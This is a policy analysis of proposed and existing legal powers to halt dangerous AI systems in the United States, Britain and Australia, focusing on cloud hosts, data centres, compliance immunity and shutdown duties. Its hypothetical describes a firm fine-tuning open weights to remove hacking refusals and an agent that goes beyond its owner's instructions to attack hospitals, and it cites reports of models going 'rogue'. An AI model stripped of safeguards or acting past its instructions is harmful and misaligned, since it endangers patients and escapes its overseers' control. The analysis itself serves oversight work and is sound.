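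A host that does hear of an order gets few procedural rights. Only the developer may request the expedited hearing on a provisional order or apply to have an order rescinded. If the Attorney General sues the host for penalties, the host can dispute that it took part in the suspended activity, but it cannot challenge the validity of a final order, even though it was not guaranteed a hearing in the proceeding that produced it.

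Whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers a compute provider depends on what the provider sells. The sponsors talk about developers, but a company can be a covered entity without having developed anything. The company must operate the model, or a system that includes it, offer it to others through an online service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A cloud company that sells access to another firm's frontier model through its own service, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude, could meet all three conditions. A firm that only rents out machines would normally fail the first two, because its customer operates the model and offers it to users. It is also unclear whether server rent would count as revenue "from" the model.

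Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and annually after that. It might try to add GPU rental firms and data centers, and the factors it must consider are broad enough to support an argument for doing so. But a court could reasonably doubt that Congress meant an update to bring in a different kind of business. In the meantime, the preparedness duty would reach providers indirectly. A developer on rented machines may need its provider's help to guarantee a shutdown, so it would have to write that help into the contract. The provider would then owe the duty only to its customer, not to the government, so the duty would be of little use if the customer were the problem.

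### Who gets immunity

Neither July bill gives compute providers compliance immunity or a safe harbor. If a cloud company stopped a suspended model, a clinic's emergency triage tool stopped working as a result, and a harmed patient sued, the company would have to rely on general law. It would have a good defense if the order bound the company, because American courts generally will not award damages under state law for an act that federal law required.

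The defense is weaker when the host cannot be sure that the order binds it. If a court later decided that the host was not a participant, the halt would have been voluntary. An uncertain host would risk a fine of $10 million a day if it kept running and a lawsuit from its customers if it halted. The fine is a greater danger than a lawsuit from most customers, so the host would probably halt, and it would have little reason to keep the halt narrow.

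Congress has already written immunity for compliance into the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry in the interests of national defense. Companies are not liable for damages that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A similar one-sentence provision would remove most of the host's problem.

The broad immunity in the FRONTIER Act goes to auditors. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. If a model the auditor assessed later caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the auditor under federal or state law except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear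 and convincing evidence. The bill would not treat an auditor's conduct as willful misconduct if the auditor followed its legal obligations and the department's guidance.

This immunity covers a different mistake from the one that worries a host, which is halting a harmless model. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The immunity protects an auditor that misses a real danger. But if an auditor raises a false alarm and the Secretary suspends a harmless model, no catastrophic risk has materialized, so the immunity would probably not cover the developer's claim. Protecting nobody after a wrongful halt is an odd choice for a bill meant to get dangerous models stopped quickly.

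### The proposals of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three newer frontier AI proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

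That is a large change from the first FRONTIER Act, in July, which would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan named California's SB 53 among the laws the bill was aimed at. Under the July text, California could still have brought back SB 1047's cluster duty, because requiring compute providers to know their customers and be able to shut them off falls outside all three areas.

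The MONITOR Act goes furthest in controlling models before release. Developers would need a license to release an advanced model, and a model that was denied one would have few users for a host to cut off. But because licensing happens before release, it does little about an approved model that someone later turns into a hacking agent. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

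Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, wrote the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office promises civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The publicity for these proposals describes powers over developers and models. It leaves open whether a cloud host would have to obey an emergency order and whether a company that obeyed would be immune. These omissions are weak evidence of what the bills contain, since the sponsors' section-by-section summary of the July FRONTIER Act omits both the bill's participation clause and its immunity for auditors. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments in November, so compute providers and their customers had a chance to raise both questions before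 the text was final.

### What companies have said

Industry has said much more about federal AI regulation in general than about emergency shutdowns. Industry, labor and civil society groups opposed the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In statements collected by Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Alliance for a Better Future called the July version a serious step forward, and Fathom, which campaigns for a market in independent AI verifiers, praised it for relying on such verifiers.

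The AI Kill Switch Act's announced supporters are all advocacy groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, with no AI developers or cloud companies among them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued for the bill on commercial grounds, saying that developers able to shut down their agents will win customers their competitors cannot. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a reporter's question about the bill, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, an article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

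Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than under current law. This is a critic's reading, but it suggests a developer can favor federal regulation in principle and still resist a strong power to stop its products.

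Cloud companies' views on the participation clause would be more useful than any of this, but the companies do not seem to have stated them publicly. They may be content with bills that apply to others.

Support in Congress is growing. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that after the Hugging Face intrusion one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee mainly responsible for the bill, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

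### A modified model on rented servers

Suppose a frontier developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A small company downloads them and trains the model a little further, using 10²² operations, to remove its refusals to help with hacking. It then runs the modified model as an agent on machines rented from a GPU provider. The agent begins shutting down hospital systems in several cities, and the small company does not answer its phone. The Secretary of Commerce is convinced that more than 50 people could die.

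Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue an order that names the original developer and its model. The order automatically covers modified versions, including the agent's model, but this does not settle who must obey it. The developer must obey, yet it has nothing to switch off. The small company is not the developer's affiliate or successor, and downloading a file under a public license would not normally make it an assignee. It is also not acting in concert with the developer, which may never have heard of it. The rental firm is working with the small company and has no dealings with the developer, so the participation clause probably does not cover it either.

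The Secretary could instead try to treat the small company itself as a frontier developer. The bill counts the original training run toward a modified model's total, so the modified model is clearly a frontier model. It is much less clear that the small company "has trained" it with more than 10²⁶ operations, since the company did only one part in 20,000 of the work. If a court accepted the argument, an order against the small company would also bind the rental firm once the firm knew of it. But the order takes effect only when it is served, so the Secretary would first have to find the small company, which is not answering its phone.

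The AI Kill Switch Act would work less well here, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have nobody to send a useful order to. The original developer may be a covered entity, but it cannot stop a copy on somebody else's machines. The small company is not covered because it does not earn $500 million a year from the model, and the rental firm is not covered because it neither operates the model nor offers it to anyone.

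Licensing under the MONITOR Act might have prevented the weights from being published. If the regulator approved the release, withdrawing approval later would not delete the copies. SB 1047's cluster duty came closest to addressing the problem, since it covered whatever models a customer was running. But a customer with a few machines would have fallen far below its threshold, and nobody could have ordered the shutdown.

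The gap opens when the people running a model have no connection with the company that first trained it, which is normal for open-weight models and certain for stolen ones. If the original developer were running the modified model on the same rented servers, the FRONTIER Act would bind it directly and would probably bind the rental firm too. Without that connection, the rental firm is the only party that officials can readily find and that can stop the agent. The firm can still act under its contract, which gives it uncertain protection, but no official can make it act. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary serve an order on whoever supplies the computers, with immunity for obeying it. A British proposal already directs its orders at data centers.

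## The British proposal to order data centers to shut down

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. It would update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, the country's cybersecurity rules for essential services, and extend them to data centers, among others. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to amend the bill to let ministers order a data center to shut down, regardless of who had developed the AI system running inside it. The American bills lack this power. ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent signed it.

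### What counts as an emergency

Sobel's amendment is new clause 12, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would allow regulations that empower the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, to direct the shutdown of a data center or of AI systems in it. Nobody could order a shutdown until ministers had written those regulations. The Secretary would then need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

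1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system, broadly one that an essential service depends on.
2. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk. This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

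The grounds must be reasonable but may turn out to be wrong, so a halt could be lawful even if it was a mistake. The clause has no numerical threshold like the FRONTIER Act's 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the minister would have to judge what "large-scale" means.

In the hospital example, the minister probably could not act at nine o'clock, when the agent is only trying passwords and has compromised nothing. If the agent got in and began locking patient records, that would be a compromise, but disruption at one group of hospitals might still not count as large-scale.

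The second condition causes a bigger problem because the clause defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to those who run essential services. A popular chatbot meets that definition, but a model still in training does not, nor does an agent that one small customer runs for its own purposes. Since "used or deployed" is part of the definition of an emergency, the minister could not shut down even the whole building because of such an agent.

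As drafted, the power would help only once an AI system was widely available and had compromised something. That undercuts part of the campaigners' case. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, argued that the power would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

### What operators would have to do

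The regulations would have to impose requirements on the operators of data centers where people train or run AI. The clause lists four subjects:

- the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
- a secure channel through which the minister can reach the operator
- regular emergency exercises, to check that the operator can receive an order safely and carry it out
- a review before the data center restarts, including an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence

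The proposal would impose a duty to prepare for a shutdown. This is more practical than SB 1047's duty, which required a shutdown capability but no rehearsals or communication line to the authorities. A data center operator can already cut the power to a rack, but it may never have practiced doing so on a minister's order in the middle of the night, and it may have no way to confirm that the order came from the minister.

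The clause also provides for guidance to planning and licensing authorities on using their powers to support the scheme. For instance, a local council might ask for shutdown equipment before it approves a new site.

The restart rule could be hard on landlords because, if a tenant's AI system caused the emergency, the landlord would have to help prevent a recurrence in software it cannot access. The clause does not name anyone to approve the restart, and a shutdown order has no expiry date. However, the minister would have to report each order and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses.

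An operator that fails to meet any of these requirements commits an offence, but the list does not include refusing to shut down. The list is not exhaustive, so ministers could add refusal through the regulations, and presumably would. On the clause's wording alone, however, an operator with the right equipment and a perfect record of exercises could refuse an order without clearly committing an offence.

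The same omission affects the Secretary's power to act directly. The regulations could allow the Secretary, or someone the Secretary designates, to close premises, turn off systems and take any other action necessary to control the risk. This power requires a reasonable belief that someone has committed the offence, is committing it or may be about to. If refusing to shut down is not an offence, the Secretary may have no power to enter the building of a well-prepared operator that refuses. But an operator that skipped its exercises could in theory face closure when nothing dangerous was running, though a court would probably resist that reading. Making refusal an offence and limiting direct action to emergencies would solve both problems.

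### No protection for an operator that obeys

New clause 12 contains no compliance immunity or safe harbor. If an operator shuts down on the minister's order and its customers sue, the operator has to rely on its contracts and general law for a defense, which would often be enough.

That protection is weaker for a landlord that has to cut off a whole rack to stop one AI system. The clause also does not require the minister to prefer the narrowest order that would work, so the minister could close an entire data center even if the operator could isolate the AI system. Shutting down a large facility might disrupt more essential services than the AI system had.

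The proposal's only mention of money is a power for the High Court to order compensation, which an operator or provider can apply for after the minister has taken direct action. The clause does not specify who pays, though presumably the government would. Customers cannot apply, and neither can an operator that obeys promptly. That operator could seek judicial review of the order, but English courts rarely award damages in those cases. An operator that cooperates is therefore worse off than one that waits for officials to turn off the machines, which is the wrong incentive in an emergency. Australia's comparable power avoids this by combining the duty to obey with immunity.

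Operators would also get less warning than Computer Weekly reported. The proposal's text requires notice only of direct action the minister has already taken, whereas the article said the government would have to give as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown so that operators could challenge it in court.

### The version in the House of Lords

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists new clause 12 among the proposals that MPs debated together on June 16. The bill left the Commons that day without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version for the Lords committee that met in early September. The revised text is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

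| | Commons version | Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| What the minister can shut down | A data center, or AI systems that it makes widely available | A data center, or AI systems deployed on a substantial scale |
| Which AI systems can cause an emergency | Only widely available ones | Any that operate from data centers, or that are deployed on a substantial scale |
| Who must prepare | Data center operators | Data center operators and "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI on a substantial scale |
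| Maximum penalty | None stated | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The most useful change is to the definition of an emergency. A small customer's private agent can now trigger the power because it operates from a data center. But the minister can single out an AI system only if someone has deployed it on a substantial scale. To stop the private agent, the minister would have to close the whole data center, even if its operator could switch off the right machine in seconds. Allowing orders against any AI system that is causing the emergency would fix this.

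Suppose the small company with the modified open-weight model, which no official could stop under the American bills, rents its machines in Britain. If the GPU rental firm runs its own data center, the Lords version would allow an order to close the data center, which is crude but would stop the agent. If the rental firm instead leases floor space from a landlord, it would have no duty to prepare, because it doesn't operate the data center and isn't an AI provider, since its customers do the deploying. The landlord would have the duties but could only cut the power, even though the rental firm is the business best able to turn off one customer.

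The August text also has a numbering error, because the sponsors inserted a paragraph on prison sentences without updating the cross-references after it. As a result, the safeguard that requires officials to tell operators about the High Court refers to the paragraph on sentences instead of the one on direct action. The error is easy to correct, but operators would want it fixed before they could face prison under the clause.

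### The government's reason for refusing

The government did not endorse the Commons version and declined to accept the Lords one, on the grounds that people could still build or misuse dangerous models abroad.

A British power to close data centers might not stop people in Britain from using a dangerous model, which is a good argument against relying on that power alone. Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no developer of general-purpose frontier models and depends on American and Chinese ones. People in Britain who use a dangerous model may be connecting to servers in another country. If a minister closed servers in Britain, the developer could send their users to a data center in Ireland.

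That argument is much weaker against a power to halt systems running in Britain, because the power depends on where the machines are. A British order could stop an agent that was attacking hospitals from a data center outside London, even if an American company had trained its model. The halt might not last if the agent's owner had other machines ready abroad. But if every government declined to take the power for that reason, none of them could order the system to be halted.

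The government could have made better arguments. Closing a data center would harm everyone else who depends on it, and the bill already gives ministers a power that might serve the same purpose.

### Whether national-security directions already reach data centers

Clause 43 of the bill lets the Secretary of State order a regulated company to take or avoid a particular action when a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk. This power is broad enough to include switching off a machine, and many data centers would be regulated companies. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said the bill uses a data center's capacity as a proxy for how essential it is. Smaller data centers that supply essential services could be covered in part as critical suppliers.

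The difficulty is whose system has to be compromised. Government amendments from early September, in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026), specify a system that the company receiving the direction uses or relies on for its essential work. The government describes this as a drafting change, so it presumably thought the bill already meant that. If an agent breaks into the data center's own control systems, the condition is clearly met. But if the data center is working normally and a paying customer uses it to attack hospitals, the compromised systems belong to the hospitals. The definition of a compromise includes "exploitation" of a system, so a minister could argue that the agent is exploiting its host's machines. A court might accept that argument, but it is a weak basis for an emergency order.

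The other weakness is coverage, because the bill regulates companies that society depends on, and a dangerous agent can run at a company that nobody depends on. The September amendments would let ministers direct businesses that the normal rules don't cover if they carry out an essential activity or supply something essential to one. In urgent cases, ministers could name such businesses immediately, and Parliament would have 28 days to approve. Baroness Kidron separately proposed covering any data center whose failure would have a significant impact, whatever its size. Neither change would cover a small GPU rental firm that society doesn't depend on, even if one of its customers were attacking hospitals.

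The September amendments would also let ministers order a company to stop using a supplier's goods or services if they posed a risk to national security. If the dangerous system were an AI service that power companies and hospitals had connected to their own networks, ministers could order them to disconnect it and leave the data center running. This would protect those customers without the collateral damage of a shutdown, but it would not stop the system from attacking anyone else.

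Directions are also subject to less disclosure than Sobel's clause would require. Hansard (2026) records that a minister promised in a letter to lay copies before Parliament by default, with other forms of scrutiny where national security prevents it. The seven-day report in new clause 12 has no national security exception. Clement-Jones also proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal against penalties for disobeying a direction, with the tribunal deciding the merits for itself, as the Lords Constitution Committee had recommended.

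Clause 43 therefore imposes a suspension duty on some data centers in some emergencies. Unlike Sobel's clause, it includes no specific preparation for an AI shutdown, so an operator could receive a valid direction and then have to work out how to obey it.

### What operators have said

The industry has said little publicly about the proposal. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, called it "a necessary safeguard" in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. But he thought it would solve only half the problem, because Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies gives those companies and their governments a kill switch of their own. He wanted the power paired with a preference for British suppliers in government purchasing. Civo would gain from that preference, but Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy shows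 that his worry is real.

MPs had already rejected a milder step in that direction on June 16, voting 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required a government strategy on dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page lists evidence submitted in February by the trade body techUK, VIRTUS Data Centres and Microsoft, months before the debate on Sobel's clause. No trade body's position on the clause itself is known. Operators may have seen no need to lobby against a proposal the government was already refusing, so their silence is poor evidence that they would accept the duty, particularly with prison sentences attached and no immunity.

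### The October amendment and the state of the bill

By September the government was exploring targeted measures on national security but would not support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. On October 19 it proposed its own AI amendment to the cybersecurity bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the stated aim was to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and consultation with industry would follow.

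Smith, who opposes the amendment, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models, and sanction those that refuse. The developer of a model used by a data center or an energy company could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith fears that developers will respond by releasing models later in Britain, and cites research finding that they have already delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases there compared with the United States.

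Neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown. Inspection and testing might prevent some emergencies and could help officials decide when a halt is justified, but officials would still need another power to stop the machines. The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the government's reason for refusing the shutdown clause. Ministers objected that a British power could not deal with models abroad, then asked for powers over the foreign companies that make them.

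In late October the bill was at its last substantive stage for amendments, and a debate on the government's clause was expected on October 26. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British AI regulation. Chris Bloore, an MP on the committee, had signed Sobel's clause.

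## Australia's statute: a duty to obey joined to immunity

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* can force a data center to shut down a customer's system and, unlike Sobel's amendment, protects operators that obey. The Act covers eleven sectors, including health care, energy, and data storage and processing, and since December 2021 it has let the government direct companies during serious cyber incidents. Its main emergency power depends on how much harm an incident could do, whatever technology causes it, though Parliament did not write the law with AI in mind.

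### The three powers

Part 3A of the Act contains the emergency powers. The Minister for Home Affairs must personally authorize each use, on an application from the Secretary, the civil servant who runs the department.

| | Information-gathering direction | Action direction | Intervention request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Makes a company hand over information that helps officials decide whether to use other powers | Makes a company do, or stop doing, a specified thing | Sends in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency, to work on the company's computers |
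| Type of incident | Any serious incident | Any serious incident | Cyber security incidents only |
| Must the company be unwilling or unable to respond? | No | Yes | Yes, and an action direction would not work |
| Who must agree | The Minister | The Minister | The Minister, the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister |
| Maximum penalty for refusal | 150 penalty units | Two years in prison, 120 penalty units, or both | 150 penalty units for refusing ASD access or help |
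| Immunity from damages | None stated | Yes | Yes, for giving access or help |

All three powers share some conditions. An incident must have happened, be under way or be imminent, and it must affect, or be likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset. There must be a material risk of serious harm to national security, defence, or the social or economic stability of Australia or its people, though a declared national emergency can take the place of this requirement. The Minister must also conclude that no other Australian regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively.

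For an action direction, the Minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The direction must be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible, and the Minister must consider how it would affect the company's business and the working of its systems. A Department of Home Affairs flow chart shows that officials seek voluntary cooperation first and use the powers only if that fails. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Government Assistance* guidance calls the powers a last resort.

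The company normally sees a draft of the authorization and has 24 hours to respond. The Minister can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose, and can authorize a direction orally. An authorization lasts at most 20 days. The Minister can issue a new one when it expires, but must consider how many there have already been. The Minister must also revoke an authorization that is no longer needed.

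The fines are low. A penalty unit was worth A$330 from November 2024, so 120 units came to A$39,600. Australian courts can generally fine a company five times the amount for an individual, or about A$198,000 here. By contrast, the July FRONTIER Act would allow fines of US$10 million a day. A company's managers would probably risk prison only if they had helped it commit the offense. A company that took all reasonable steps to comply has a defense, which would help a provider that lacked the technical means to obey.

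An operator may worry more about an intervention request than about the fine. Under such a request, ASD staff could change how a computer works, delete data, disconnect a machine from its network or remove it from the building. Police could use reasonable force against property, but not against people, to get them in. The government could therefore stop a system even if the operator refused to help.

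### What the 2024 amendments widened

Until 2024 all three powers required a cyber security incident. The government found this too narrow after criminals stole customer data from the telecom company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in 2022. Clare O'Neil, then the Minister for Home Affairs, called the law "bloody useless" in February 2023. The law helped officials respond to an attack in progress but did little to help with later tasks, such as getting details of stolen identity documents to banks.

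Information-gathering and action directions now apply to serious incidents of any kind, including floods and equipment failures. An action direction can also require one company to share personal information with another, if the minister responsible for privacy law agrees. Intervention requests still apply only to cyber security incidents.

The Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* Act (2024) also extended the law to many of the data systems that critical companies run themselves. If a hospital runs its own patient-record system and an attack on that system could disrupt the hospital, the Act treats the system as part of the hospital. An attack on the records then counts as an attack on a critical asset, even if the wards keep working.

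### A dangerous agent in an Australian data center

Suppose the small company with the modified open-weight model rents its machines in Sydney, and its agent is shutting down hospital systems in several Australian cities. The Australian Act handles this case better than the American bills, which did not let officials give orders to anyone who could help, and better than the revised British clause, which would have let officials close the whole building.

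A hospital with a general intensive care unit is a critical infrastructure asset, and attacks on several such hospitals would very probably threaten the stability of the country or its people. The attacked asset must be critical, but the Minister can direct any company that owns, operates or manages an asset relating to one of the eleven sectors. Rented computers almost certainly relate to one of these, data storage and processing, so the Minister could direct the GPU rental firm, however small, or the landlord whose building it uses.

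A direction to "do, or refrain from doing" a specified thing could require the firm to suspend the account, isolate a server or cut the power to a rack. The Act does not expressly require the Minister to choose the narrowest halt that would work, but the Minister would struggle to justify closing a building as proportionate if the rental firm could isolate one machine.

The original hospital example is harder because, at nine o'clock, the agent is only trying stolen passwords at one group of hospitals. The Minister could treat a break-in as imminent, but even a successful attack on one group might not threaten national stability, so the cloud company would probably have to decide for itself.

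A direction must also match the authorization exactly, and the Minister must name each company that will receive one. Under the Act, the Minister cannot authorize directions to a whole class of companies, such as every GPU rental firm in Australia, so if the agent restarted with a different provider, the Minister would have to authorize another direction.

It is less certain that a rogue agent's attack counts as a cyber security incident. The definition covers unauthorized access to computers or interference with them, where "unauthorized" means that the *person* who caused the access or interference was not entitled to cause it. The Act does not require anyone to identify that person. But if an agent went far beyond its owner's instructions, the owner could argue that no person caused the intrusion.

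The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a consultation paper, accepts that the definition is uncertain for automated systems. It proposes stating that an intrusion can qualify even if an AI tool carried it out. The change would also cover an authorized AI system that becomes "materially uncontrolled" and causes cyber security harm. Ordinary bugs and model errors would remain outside the definition. The uncertainty no longer matters for an action direction, because any serious incident is enough, but it could still prevent ASD from intervening if the rental firm refused to obey.

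### A dangerous training run

The emergency powers are much weaker against a model that has not yet harmed anyone. Officials who feared what a model in training might become would have to show that an incident was imminent and likely to affect a critical asset. A general worry about the model's abilities would not be enough.

An older power in Part 3 of the Act might help. Under section 32, the Minister can direct the operator of a critical asset if there is a risk of an act that would be prejudicial to security, even if no incident has begun. But the Minister must first try to negotiate in good faith, and must normally allow 28 days for comment, or less in urgent cases. ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, must also have made an adverse security assessment of the company to be directed. That requirement makes little sense when the company is an innocent data center and the threat comes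 from its customer. "Security" also refers mainly to threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, and a reckless but loyal AI developer might not pose any of these.

In March 2026 the government proposed dropping the requirement for an ASIO assessment, according to Ashurst's *Your Board, Their Rules*. In the same consultation, it proposed raising the maximum penalty for disobedience from 250 units to 2,000, according to Thomsons, another law firm. The legislation had not appeared by July (Mallesons, 2026). If Parliament passes the changes, section 32 would become a more plausible way to stop a training run, though the narrow meaning of "security" would remain a problem.

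Section 32 also applies only to critical assets, and many AI data centers may not qualify. A data center must generally be used wholly or mainly to handle important data for governments or critical infrastructure companies, and its operator must know this. A cluster that trains models for startups would usually fail that test. In a 2026 paper, the department proposes to cover shared data centers by size instead, starting at one megawatt of computing equipment. Commercial sites typically run from about 15 megawatts to well over 100, so most of them would become critical. The consultation closed on July 31, and the department was still treating the changes as proposals.

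### What the immunity covers

A company that obeys an action direction in good faith is not liable for damages for what it did to comply. The Act also protects the company's staff, other companies in its group and contractors that provide services to it. The statute grants this immunity automatically, although the official guidance describes it as something the Minister gives.

The immunity applies no matter who sues. If a landlord cuts power to a whole rack, neither the other customers on it nor a patient who misses treatment as a result can recover damages from the landlord. This removes the landlord's main reason to hesitate, but people who did nothing wrong bear the loss. The government must pay compensation if the Act results in an acquisition of property on unfair terms, but a temporary halt probably would not count as an acquisition.

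A company that receives a direction is immune only for acts done "in compliance with" it, which might not include suspending a whole account when the direction names one agent. The wording for contractors and sister companies is broader and covers anything done in good faith to *facilitate* compliance. An outside technician who switched off too much could therefore be better protected than the cloud company that received the direction. Giving everyone the broader wording would be an easy improvement.

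The immunity also covers only damages, so a regulator could still seek penalties under another law. Part 3A contains no immunity for a company that hands over information. A customer whose records went to the government might sue for breach of contract, although the company could reply that the law compelled the disclosure.

The Act contains no safe harbor, so a cloud company that cuts off the agent before a direction arrives has only its contract to protect it. The Minister can direct a company only if it is unwilling or unable to respond, so a company willing to halt the agent never gets the immunity. A cautious company could get around this by telling officials that it will act only under a direction, and the Minister could then reasonably conclude that it is unwilling. But this rewards companies for holding back during an emergency. Allowing the Minister to direct a company that consents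 would solve the problem.

### The fear that officials would cause outages

In 2020 and 2021, technology companies objected most strongly to letting officials take charge of systems those officials did not understand. Microsoft argued that a government would create danger by directing a company's response without fully knowing the situation and the technology. It compared the first hours of an attack, when even a company's own experts often lack a clear picture, to the fog of war, and argued that orders from outsiders would add to the confusion.

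Amazon Web Services called the draft powers overly broad. It asked what would trigger them, how officials would judge whether a direction would improve matters, and whether a company could appeal. The Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also objected to the intervention powers. The Department of Home Affairs (2020) defended the powers in the explanatory document published with the draft, arguing that essential services had become so interconnected that one failure could cascade through the economy.

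The companies had a good argument against intervention requests. A large cloud runs on software that its own engineers built over many years, so an ASD team arriving mid-incident could easily disable something that thousands of customers depend on. The argument is weaker against an action direction, which the company's own engineers carry out, and weaker still against an order to stop one customer's workload, something cloud companies do routinely. The main danger of such an order is that officials would name the wrong account or fail to realize what else depends on the workload, as with the clinics' appointment system.

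Microsoft also argued that companies have as strong an incentive as the government to protect their own networks. This argument is persuasive when someone attacks the cloud company itself. But when a paying customer uses an uncompromised cloud service to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear most of the harm, and the company's incentive to stop it may be much weaker than the government's.

The government kept the powers. In September 2021 Parliament's intelligence and security committee recommended passing them quickly, together with incident reporting, and leaving the other obligations for a second bill. The government did so, and the provisions that had most alarmed the cloud companies became law first. It also agreed to more oversight, under which the Secretary must report to the committee on any incident in which officials use the powers. In 2022 Parliament extended the immunity to sister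 companies and contractors.

The final Act resolves some of Amazon's questions by setting out triggers and requiring the Minister to consider side effects. But a direction counts as technically feasible if the company can carry it out, even if doing so would be dangerous. The Minister considers that danger when judging proportionality, and does not have to obtain independent technical advice first. The 24-hour consultation is the company's best chance to warn that a direction would cause an outage, but the Minister can skip it in the most urgent cases, when a mistake is most likely.

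Amazon got little of what it wanted on appeals. Australia's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* excluded decisions under Part 3A from the ordinary statute on judicial review. A company can still use the constitution and the Federal Court's general powers to challenge a direction as unlawful, but a court would not normally reconsider whether the direction was wise.

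The companies had also objected to a provision that let officials make operators of the most important systems install government reporting software. The department's 2026 paper partly vindicates them. It proposes to repeal the whole set of reporting obligations that includes this provision, and describes those obligations as unused and difficult to operate.

### An untested power

No use of the Part 3A powers appears to have become public. That alone is weak evidence that they haven't been used, because the existence of a direction can be protected information that companies may disclose only in limited circumstances. But the Minister must also give Parliament yearly statistics on the powers, so frequent secret use is unlikely. The separate power in section 32 also seems to be unused. In a submission, the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD, 2026) said it understood that no minister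 had ever exercised that power, and argued that the government had not made a strong case for expanding it.

The most recent official review, Slay's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), found that the Act had made company boards more aware of risks and had improved incident reporting. But most respondents thought the Act was not equipped for emerging threats, and Slay noted that it does not explicitly address risks from AI. She recommended replacing the light-touch approach with real enforcement of penalties, and wanted the government to examine powers to intervene earlier. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, her review also counted as the reforms' formal evaluation, which had been due in 2028. Its evidence included 50 public submissions, a survey of 89 people and discussions with more than 600. Such evidence is a reasonable guide to whether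 companies find the law confusing, but it can't show whether an emergency direction would work.

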